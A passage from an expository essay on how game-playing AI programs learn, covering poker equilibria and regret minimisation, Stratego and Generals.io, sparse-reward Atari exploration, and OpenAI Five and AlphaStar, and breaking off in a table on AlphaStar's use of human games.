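which equals −1 when p is ¼. If player 1 bets every king and a third of the jacks, one bet in four is a bluff, and player 2 gains nothing by switching between calling and folding. A similar calculation shows that player 2 should call with a third of the queens.

These frequencies belong to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats.

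Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses against a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy does. In Kuhn poker, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand in equilibrium, because player 2 has the advantage of acting second. If player 1 bluffs with every jack and otherwise plays the same way, a perfect opponent calls with every queen and wins 5/18 of a chip per hand. The exploitability is therefore 4/18, or about 0.22 chips per hand. A computer calculates this exactly by finding the best reply across all six possible deals, so luck doesn't affect the result.

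### Learning from regret

Poker programs find such strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play in which the program keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision. After each round it updates the total:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

Here v(a) is what action a would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy, and v̄ is what the program's current mix of actions earned. In the next round the program picks actions in proportion to their regrets, ignoring negative regrets.

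Player 1 holds the jack in Kuhn poker, and in the first round both players choose every option half the time. A bet wins one chip if player 2 folds and loses two if player 2 calls, so it is worth −0.5. A check is worth −1.25, because player 1 loses one chip if player 2 also checks and an average of 1.5 if player 2 bets. The average of the two is −0.875. Betting therefore has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375, so in the second round player 1 always bets the jack.

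Player 2 has been learning too and now calls with every queen and king. Betting with the jack loses two chips, while checking would have lost one. The regret for betting stays at 0.375, because player 1 always bet the jack this round, and the regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625. So in the third round player 1 bluffs 37.5% of the time. The strategies keep fluctuating, but in games of this type their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

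The full method weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that decision, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". That weight is the same in every round for player 1's first decision, so the example leaves it out.

### Why chess search fails with hidden cards

Look-ahead search in chess relies on giving each position a single value. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, show why this fails when information is hidden, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret. A program looking one move ahead assumes that player 2 will choose each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will always play paper.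 The value of rock depends on how often player 1 plays it. Similarly, the value of betting a king in Kuhn poker depends on how often player 1 bets a jack.

For years, programs avoided the problem by computing a strategy for the whole game in advance. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so they solved a much smaller version in which, for example, a bet of $101 counted as $100 and similar hands counted as one. The resulting strategies had serious weaknesses. Exact exploitability can't be computed for the full game, but a technique called local best response gives a lower bound on it by looking for profitable replies to a program's known probabilities. It won more than 3,000 mbb a hand from each of four such programs, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Two of them, Act1 and Slumbot, were within 20 mbb of each other in direct play, but the largest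 losses it found were 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot.

DeepStack instead solved each situation as it arose. It looked a few actions ahead, then used a neural network to estimate the value of every hand each player might hold, based on the pot, the shared cards and the probability of each hand. Its developers used CFR to approximately solve 10 million random situations and trained the main network on the solutions, so the training needed no human games. Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack and lost at least 350 mbb a hand to it. DeepStack could still have weaknesses, because the technique checks only simple replies.

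Brown and Sandholm (2017) built the rival program Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It used a complete strategy for the simplified game as a blueprint and worked out a more detailed one late in each hand. To keep the new strategy safe, the program let an imagined opponent quit and collect what its hand was worth under the blueprint. It then looked for a strategy that gave the opponent no more than that amount.

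### Four programs and their tests

Limit hold'em is far smaller, with between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ decision points, and in 2015 a program named Cepheus essentially solved it using a faster version of CFR. The evidence is a calculation of how close its strategy comes to perfect play, which didn't require the matches against human opponents that the no-limit programs needed.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb a hand) | 95% interval |
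|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015, limit | None needed | – | – | – |
| DeepStack, match in 2016 | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 44,852 | 486, with AIVAT | ±40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about ±80 |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy against five humans | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 48, with AIVAT | ±49 |
| Pluribus, 2019, five copies against one human | 2 professionals, 5,000 hands each | 10,000 | 32, with AIVAT | ±29 |

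DeepStack has the narrowest confidence interval relative to its winning margin, but Brown and Sandholm object that its opponents were not specialists in heads-up play. The objection is fair, although they were describing a competitor's program. Only 11 of the 33 players finished the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

Libratus faced stronger opponents in Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Carnegie Mellon put its final lead at $1,766,250 in chips. That is $14.72 a hand with a $100 big blind, so the published 147 mbb per hand was calculated from the raw chip totals. The interval in the table is calculated from the published p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that hands are independent. The hands weren't quite independent, because each night Libratus computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

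Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes their place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. CFR also doesn't reliably reach an equilibrium with more than two players. No calculation could therefore show that Pluribus was sound, so Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat elite professionals consistently instead.

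The evidence from play is weaker than the word "superhuman" suggests. Pluribus's margin of 48 mbb against five humans is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but the two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. Its fixed strategy held up over twelve days in which the professionals could look for patterns, but that is a much weaker search for flaws than training a program to find them, as researchers did with KataGo.

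### Stratego and Generals.io

A player in Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to consider each one. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), therefore learned by self-play without search. It reached the level of human experts and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranked third among the professional players on the Gravon games platform.

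Three years later Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with a program named Ataraxos. It also learns from self-play, but a second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network instead of considering every one, plays out candidate moves against them and shifts its choice towards the moves that do well. The researchers also had to keep the two sides of self-play from repeatedly cycling through strategies in response to each other, much as the bluffing frequencies swung in Kuhn poker, so they limited the size of each change to the policy and reduced it as training went on.

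The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had a probability of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games may not have been independent, because Niemeijer could adapt to the program while it could not adapt to him. Stratego involves bluffing and luck, but the edge was large enough to show in 20 games. For Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the researchers ran 200 games against three top players because single results vary more.

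Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In this online strategy game, players command growing armies and see only the squares near their own territory. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The longer match is convincing, but the shorter one is weaker evidence because an equal player would win 32 or more of 50 games about one time in thirty. The program also won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder.

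The program's only reward was for winning or losing, and at first this came too rarely to learn from. Players win by capturing the opponent's base, and a program moving at random hardly ever reached it. The researchers began training with the bases two to six squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. The result of a game could be checked exactly and the simulator ran over 40 million turns a second, but learning still depended on making the reward come sooner.

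### Luck and the cost of testing

Luck seems to have slowed the testing of poker programs more than their training. The clearest case is Pluribus, whose basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing would cost about $144. The main test took twelve days, and they divided $50,000 among the professionals. For Libratus, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) describes four professionals playing in parallel from morning to evening for 20 days. These figures exclude years of research on the methods, which cost far more than either the computing or the matches.

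Luck is less of a problem in training, partly because a computer can simulate many hands quickly, and partly because CFR can compare alternatives in the same deal. A person who loses after a bluff cannot replay the hand without it, but a program in self-play has access to both players' cards and strategies, so it can try the other choice and measure the difference. This removes much of the luck from the comparison.

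No one ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train the same program with and without the randomness of the cards. Luck does make training harder. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that better value estimates reduce the noise in one variant of CFR, just as they do in AIVAT. Ataraxos is also an exception to the pattern when measured in money, since Niemeijer's fee and bonuses came to $1,300, while training cost a few thousand dollars.

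Poker programs trailed professionals until 2017 because they lacked a way to search when information is hidden, not because they were hard to test. Claudico lost its match, and software could find large weaknesses in similar programs without a human player.

Poker complicates Wei's case for low noise. The result of one hand is a very noisy measure of skill, yet Libratus won less than a year after AlphaGo did. Card luck favours nobody in the long run, so it averages out over enough hands, and a simulator can play each hand with very little compute. More trials would not correct a check that is wrong in the same direction every time, such as a camera that mistakes a crumpled towel for a folded one.

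## Atari games with frequent and with rare rewards

Poker programs overcame a noisy check by playing many hands. Learning programs failed at some Atari video games for years, even though the score is exact. Since 2013 researchers have run dozens of these games on one emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console, and a second of play takes about the same amount of computing in every game. Game companies designed the games for people, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit their own methods, as *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out.

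The games differ greatly in how often a player scores. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, and points come every few seconds. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms in search of keys and treasure, and hundreds of actions can pass before the first point. The simulator, the way outcomes are checked and the computation needed for a trial are almost the same across the games, so the suite comes close to a controlled comparison of frequent and rare rewards. But the games differ in other ways too. Breakout has 4 possible actions, while Montezuma's Revenge has 18 and requires the player to remember which doors are already open, because the screen shows only one room.

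### Learning from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on seven of the games. It received the picture on the screen, the changes in the score and a signal when the game ended, but no rules. Their method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. After every action the program updates the estimate:

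Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum covers all actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less, and α is the step size, as before.

Suppose a Breakout program estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the best action in the new state also has an estimated value of 2.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. With α at 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises by a tenth of the difference, to 2.098.

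The table for noughts and crosses gave values to positions, so the program had to know which position each move would lead to. Q-learning gives values to actions, so it doesn't need that knowledge. It therefore works in a game whose rules the program doesn't know, but it cannot look ahead as AlphaZero does.

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value for each possible action. Training reduces the squared difference between that value and the target. The program acts mostly at random early in training, and the share of random actions then falls to 10%.

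Consecutive frames look nearly alike, and the program's current behavior determines what it sees next. If it tends to move left, it will mostly see and learn about the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues countered both problems with experience replay, in which the program stores its last million frames, with the actions and rewards, and trains on random samples of them, so each update mixes old and new situations. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the program played much worse without replay.

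The 2013 network beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. A larger test in 2015 covered 49 games. Researchers put the results on a common scale, on which random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100:

100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

According to the scores in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the network beat the tester on 23 games and reached at least 75 on six more, on a scale where random play is 0 and the tester is 100. In Breakout it averaged 401 points against the tester's 32, which is 1,327 on that scale. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 0 points, the same as random play, while the tester averaged 4,367.

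Frequent rewards did not guarantee success. The network reached only 13 on the scale in Ms. Pac-Man and 7 in Asteroids, although both games give points almost constantly. But improving the method helped less when rewards were rare. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares eight versions of such programs, starting each test from a position in a human's game. The Breakout score rose from 304 for the original network to 767 for the newest program. In Montezuma's Revenge, all eight scored between 13 and 84, while random play from such positions scores 25.

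### Why random exploration fails

Before the first reward, r and every value in the update rule are zero, apart from the network's random starting errors. The target is therefore also zero, so the program learns nothing about which actions are better and has to reach the first reward by luck.

An agent choosing at random among 18 actions produces a particular sequence of ten about once in 18¹⁰, or 3.6 trillion, tries. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge is more likely than that, because many different sequences lead to it. The explorer must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, descend a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each stage, and *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random play earns one reward in about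 half a million steps.

That is rare, but it can happen to a program that plays hundreds of millions of steps. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs on 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million steps of four frames each. Random play would find the first key about a thousand times in that many steps. Their standard program, which had no help in exploring, averaged 2,497 points. More trials therefore moved the score above zero, but the program then met the same problem at the next reward, further into the game.

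Salimans and Chen use a toy problem to show how the difficulty grows. A player walks along a cliff of N positions. At each one, one action leads forward and the other makes the player fall and start again, and the only reward is at the end. Random play needs about 2ᴺ tries. With a recording of a successful run, the player can start one step from the end, learn that step, then start two steps from the end, and so on. Each of the N positions then takes up to about N steps to learn, for a total of about N². With 20 positions, that is about 400 steps, compared with about a million tries for random play.

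In his essay, Wei suggests turning pass-or-fail scores into a continuous number by averaging the results of many attempts. This works when some attempts succeed. Suppose one policy succeeds in 50% of attempts and a better one in 60%. By the same kind of calculation as for poker, about 190 attempts with each are enough to detect the difference at the 95% level. Now suppose the first succeeds once in a million attempts and the second twice in a million. After a thousand attempts with each, both averages will almost certainly be zero. Telling the two policies apart takes about 11.5 million attempts with each.

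Wei was writing about benchmarks, which average results over many different problems. If some are easy, a weak system solves a few and its average can start to rise. A single hard task has no easy part unless somebody adds one, as the developers of the Generals.io program did by placing the two bases close together at first. Another option is reward shaping, which OpenAI used in Dota 2, adding hand-chosen rewards for intermediate steps. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risks with a household robot looking for a coffee machine. Rewarding the robot for getting closer in a straight line may lead it into a dead end or teach it to knock over furniture on the way.

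### Paying for novelty

A more general remedy is to reward the program for reaching situations it has rarely seen. In the simplest version, a program that has visited a state n times receives a bonus of 1/√n on top of the game's own points, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Atari screens almost never repeat exactly, so researchers estimate how similar a screen is to earlier ones and derive a count from that. In 2016 a program with such a bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 6,600 in its best run, with an average of about 3,700.

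Another version rewards the program when it fails to predict the next screen, because familiar situations should be predictable. But such a program could watch television static forever, since static is always unpredictable. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior. In their tests, the emulator sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so a program near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The program went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

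Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has fixed random settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the program has visited. The bonus is the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. The correct numbers for a given screen never change, so chance events cannot keep the error high.

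Burda and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with and without the bonus on six games with rare rewards. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of Breakout with Montezuma's Revenge, because each game is its own control.

| Game | Without bonus | With bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
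| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others, so rare rewards either have more than one cause or need more than one remedy. In another experiment, the program trained on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus as its only reward. It still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and in four of five runs with the best settings it reached 6,700 points at some stage. It scored because reaching new rooms requires collecting keys and opening doors, which earn points.

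The remaining obstacle on the first level comes more from misleading rewards than from rare ones. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, on any door. The last room is behind two doors, so a player has to save two keys for it. Opening the nearer doors earns points immediately, and the program almost always used its keys on them.

### Starting from the middle of the game

An emulator can save the complete state of a game and restore it later. Salimans and Chen used this to apply the cliff-walk idea to Montezuma's Revenge. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500, using a tool that ran the game backwards to correct their mistakes. Their program began its training games near the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score, the starting point moved back a little, until the program was playing from the beginning.

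It scored 74,500, partly by collecting diamonds that the player in the recording had missed. Programs that learned by imitating demonstrations had reached 29,384 and 41,098. This gives some support to Karpathy's low opinion of imitation, though the programs differed in other ways too. But when the emulator repeated the previous action in a quarter of frames, the average score fell to 10,000. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the method worked much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall.

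Ecoffet and colleagues did not use the human recording. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached, and it counts screens that look alike when shrunk as the same place. It picks a place from the archive, restores the saved game there, takes random actions, and adds any new places it finds. Because it explores only after returning to a place, it avoids a problem with earlier programs, which mixed random actions into the whole game and often died on the way back to the interesting part.

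This first phase produces a sequence of actions that works only if nothing unexpected happens. A second phase treats the best sequences as demonstrations and trains a policy on them with Salimans and Chen's backward method, this time with randomly repeated actions. The trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall, where earlier programs had scored nothing under the same conditions, they averaged 6,954, compared with a human average of 6,463.

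Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points when it used hand-written information about the explorer's room, position, level and keys, more than the human record of 1.2 million. The table shows what each method used besides the game's own score.

| Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge | What it used besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, 2015 | 0 | Nothing |
| Standard program in the 2018 tests | 2,497 | About 2 billion frames |
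| Visit-count bonus, 2016 | About 3,700 | An estimate of how often it had seen similar screens |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 | A bonus for unfamiliar screens |
| Single demonstration, 2018 | 74,500 (10,000 with repeated actions) | One human recording and saved game states |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 | Saved game states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, 2020 | 1,731,645 | Saved game states and hand-written features |

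Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little. But the highest scores all came from restoring saved states, which the simulator allows and which has nothing to do with checking the outcome.

The same pattern appeared outside Atari. Ecoffet and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a specified one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only for success, which software could check perfectly. A leading reinforcement learning program and one with a novelty bonus each trained for a billion frames without earning a reward. Go-Explore, again by restoring saved states, produced policies that succeeded in 99% of trials.

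### All 57 games, and a weak yardstick

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual test set. It uses 32 policies that differ in how far ahead they look and how much weight they give to a bonus for novelty, which is measured both within the current game and over the whole of training. A separate part of the program tracks which policy is earning the most points and uses it more. In some games, Agent57 begins with policies that explore and look only a short way ahead, then shifts towards ones that pursue the score.

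It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. The difficulty there is not finding a reward, because every run ends with one. The player skis downhill through gates, and the game adds five seconds for each missed gate but reports the total only at the end. The program has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a bad time. (A successor needed far less practice: in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it scores twice as much at Asteroids after 200 million frames as Agent57 does after 90 billion.)

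Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can do. In Skiing, the human score is 92% of the way from random play to the best possible time, but in Montezuma's Revenge, the average human score of 4,753 is only 0.4% of the human record. A program can therefore pass the baseline and still play far worse than a dedicated player. The baseline also differs between papers. The human score for Asteroids is 13,157 in the 2015 comparison of 49 games but 47,389 in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), although both papers give the same score for random play.

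Ecoffet and colleagues also object that the competing claim to success on all the games rests on easier, mostly deterministic games, without the randomly repeated actions that had become standard in the field. Their own program, Go-Explore, found sequences of actions with superhuman scores in all 55 games they tried, but they trained policies that could cope with this randomness for only 11. They argued that existing programs already played the other 44 well enough.

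### Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3

Later programs reached rare rewards by learning how the game works. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and practises largely on those predictions. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and craft an iron pickaxe. The researchers rewarded the program the first time it reached each of twelve milestones on the way, so it did not have to find a diamond by chance with no earlier reward.

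ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests exploration more directly. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports, in its revised version, a best score of 0.50% among leading AI models. In July 2026 the foundation measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September it measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

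Checking a solution did not become easier between March and September, so ease of verification cannot explain the rise. The models and the software around them did change. These general language models already have a great deal of knowledge from other training, much as a person who sees a key in Montezuma's Revenge already expects a door.

### Does rare reward refute the claim?

Montezuma's Revenge appears to satisfy all five of Wei's properties. Its score is objective, instant and free of noise, a computer can check thousands of games at once, and the score can rank any two attempts. If ease of training were proportional to these properties, AI should have mastered the game at about the same time as Breakout. Programs without demonstrations did not pass the average human score until 2018, and then only by earning a bonus that the game does not provide. This refutes the claim of proportionality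 if it is read literally. It does not refute Wei's other claim, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but that claim sets no date and would be hard to refute with any game.

A defender could reply that the fifth property, continuous reward, fails in practice because nearly all of a beginner's attempts score zero, so the check cannot rank them. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim by making verifiability depend on the learner as well as the task. In the same game, the score usefully ranks the attempts of a program that can already reach the first key, but not those of one that cannot.

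Programs can also learn without frequent rewards. Go gives one result after a couple of hundred moves, and AlphaZero still learned it from random play. When two copies of a program play each other, one of them wins, so the results differ from game to game even among beginners. The result of an even game gives one bit of information, the most that a win-or-lose result can give. An attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success gives about 0.00002 bits on average, so roughly 47,000 such attempts give as much information as one even game. The verifiability claim therefore needs the further condition that some of the attempts a program can already make turn out better than others. In two-player games, self-play usually meets this condition by itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers had to use novelty bonuses, a human recording or saved game states to meet it.

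## StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaZero learned Go through self-play, with the result of each game as its only reward. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the result comes after far more moves, and players cannot see most of the map.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character that grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, and the first team to destroy the main building in the other base wins. In StarCraft II, which professionals play one against one, each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands up to hundreds of units. A player with no buildings left loses. In both games the software determines the winner, so the outcome check is as exact as in chess.

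*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the program acted 7.5 times a second, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game, whereas a chess game usually lasts 80 moves and a Go game 150. At each step OpenAI Five chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. StarCraft II games take about ten minutes, but *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports about 10²⁶ choices at each step, because one action combines a command, any group of the player's units, a target and the time of the next look at the game. When *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presented software for training programs on this game, standard learning methods reached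 only about novice level, and only on short exercises.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five is a neural network with about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controls each hero. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a summary of what it has seen from one step to the next, so it can take into account an enemy who walked out of sight a minute ago.

OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The network gives each action a probability and also estimates V, the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, the program compares what followed each action with what V had predicted. The difference, called the advantage A, is positive if things went better than expected, and training then makes the action more likely. To keep a few lucky games from changing the policy too much, the method maximises

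min(kA, clip(k, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where k is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps k between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.5. Raising the probability to 12% gives 0.6. Raising it to 20% still gives 0.6, so training has no reason to go further until fresh games come in.

The program played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, mostly those that were still hard for it to beat. A program that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat older strategies.

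A training game could last up to two hours. At first the machines sent complete games, but by the time a game arrived its data could be several hours old, and the corrections computed from it were often useless or harmful. In the final system the machines sent 34-second fragments. A 45-minute game yields about 80 fragments, and only the last contains the result. For the others, the network's own estimate at the end of the fragment replaced the rest of the game, much as the later position's value did in the noughts-and-crosses update.

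OpenAI kept one training run of its Dota 2 program going for ten months, although Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules several times and OpenAI changed its own system. OpenAI estimated that restarting after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. The run's computation would have taken a single V100, the graphics processor on which KataGo trained, about 150 years at full speed. OpenAI then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. After two months and a fifth of the computation, Rerun beat the first program in over 98% of games.

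### Rewards for more than winning

OpenAI wanted the program to win but also rewarded it for many other things. Each hero on the team earned 5 points when the team won and 6 when it destroyed one of the enemy's barracks. A hero gained 0.006 points for every unit of gold and lost one point for dying. The researchers chose these numbers at the start from their own knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards.

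They then adjusted the rewards in three ways:

- They subtracted the opposing team's average from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.
- They multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of the game, because heroes collect much more late in a game than early. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points.
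- They shared rewards within the team. A hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. With τ at 0.3, a hero who earned 5 points while the others earned nothing kept 3.8, and each teammate got 0.3. OpenAI raised τ to 1 as training went on, since a team wins or loses together.

The intermediate rewards mattered partly because of the discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, as in the Atari programs. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a length of time, the horizon:

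H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its value, which is 37% when t equals H. The table gives this fraction at the start of a game for a win 45 minutes later.

| γ | Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9993 | 3 minutes | Start of Rerun | About 1 in 3 million |
| 0.9996 | 6 minutes | Later in Rerun | About 1 in 1,800 |
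| 0.9998 | 14 minutes | End of OpenAI Five's training | 4% |
| 0.99996 | 1 hour | Experiment with no reward except for the result | 47% |

Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five without ever using a horizon longer than six minutes. With a six-minute horizon, the final win hardly affects the value of an opening move, so Rerun probably learned its openings mainly from rewards for gold, towers and survival. But when OpenAI took a skilled program trained with a three-minute horizon and trained it further with longer ones, the program won more often, up to the longest horizons tried (six to twelve minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

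Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training, but in an experiment in their appendix, a small-scale version rewarded only for the result of the game still learned a good deal. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. A hand-written program that beats beginners but not amateurs scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scores 254. Learning from the result alone took many more games, and the program played the early game worse than the late game. Nobody repeated the experiment at full scale, so it is unknown whether the result alone could have produced a champion.

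Shaped rewards also had drawbacks. The game records gold as exactly as it records the winner, but gold only roughly predicts who will win. At one stage all five heroes stayed together on one of the three paths between the bases, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two. Later, a researcher found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. Training had not found this improvement, probably because it optimised the reward rather than the win rate.

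### OpenAI Five against people

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, in August 2018. After more training and changes, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. The games took 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. But OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, reasoning that most of the players who left were losing or disliked the choice of heroes. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The public matches were a wider test than the two games against OG because thousands of teams could look for weaknesses. But nobody trained a program to find them, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

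The choice of heroes also favoured the program. Normal play offers 117 heroes, but this version allowed 17, and OpenAI Five had trained on random teams drawn from them. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million ways to pick the two teams, few enough for a computer to estimate the chances of each in advance and choose its own heroes by minimax, the method chess programs use. With 117 there would be about 4.6 billion times as many. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The estimates were for games between copies of the program, so they may not have been accurate against people, but OG was also choosing from an unfamiliar selection.

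OpenAI tested whether training with more heroes would have been much harder. Early training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17. Berner and colleagues infer that the full run would also have taken about 20% longer, but they acknowledge that the slowdown could grow later in training.

### AlphaStar and its league

DeepMind's AlphaStar received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so in OpenAI's terms its horizon was infinite. Vinyals and colleagues began with imitation instead of rewards for gold or buildings. They trained the network to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. With only this training and refinement on games won by the strongest players, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

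Vinyals and colleagues say that random exploration would almost never find a good new strategy. A program that has learned to fight well with ground troops will at first use aircraft badly and lose, and a useful air strategy requires thousands of correct steps in a row. The problem is the same as in Montezuma's Revenge, except that here the program already has a strategy that works and does worse when it tries another. Human games contain examples of the other strategies. During later training, AlphaStar lost reward for drifting too far from human habits and sometimes earned extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game.

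Vinyals and colleagues measured how much this contributed, using one map, one pairing of the game's three races, and 10 billion training steps. Ratings are on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, learning from self-play alone | 149 |
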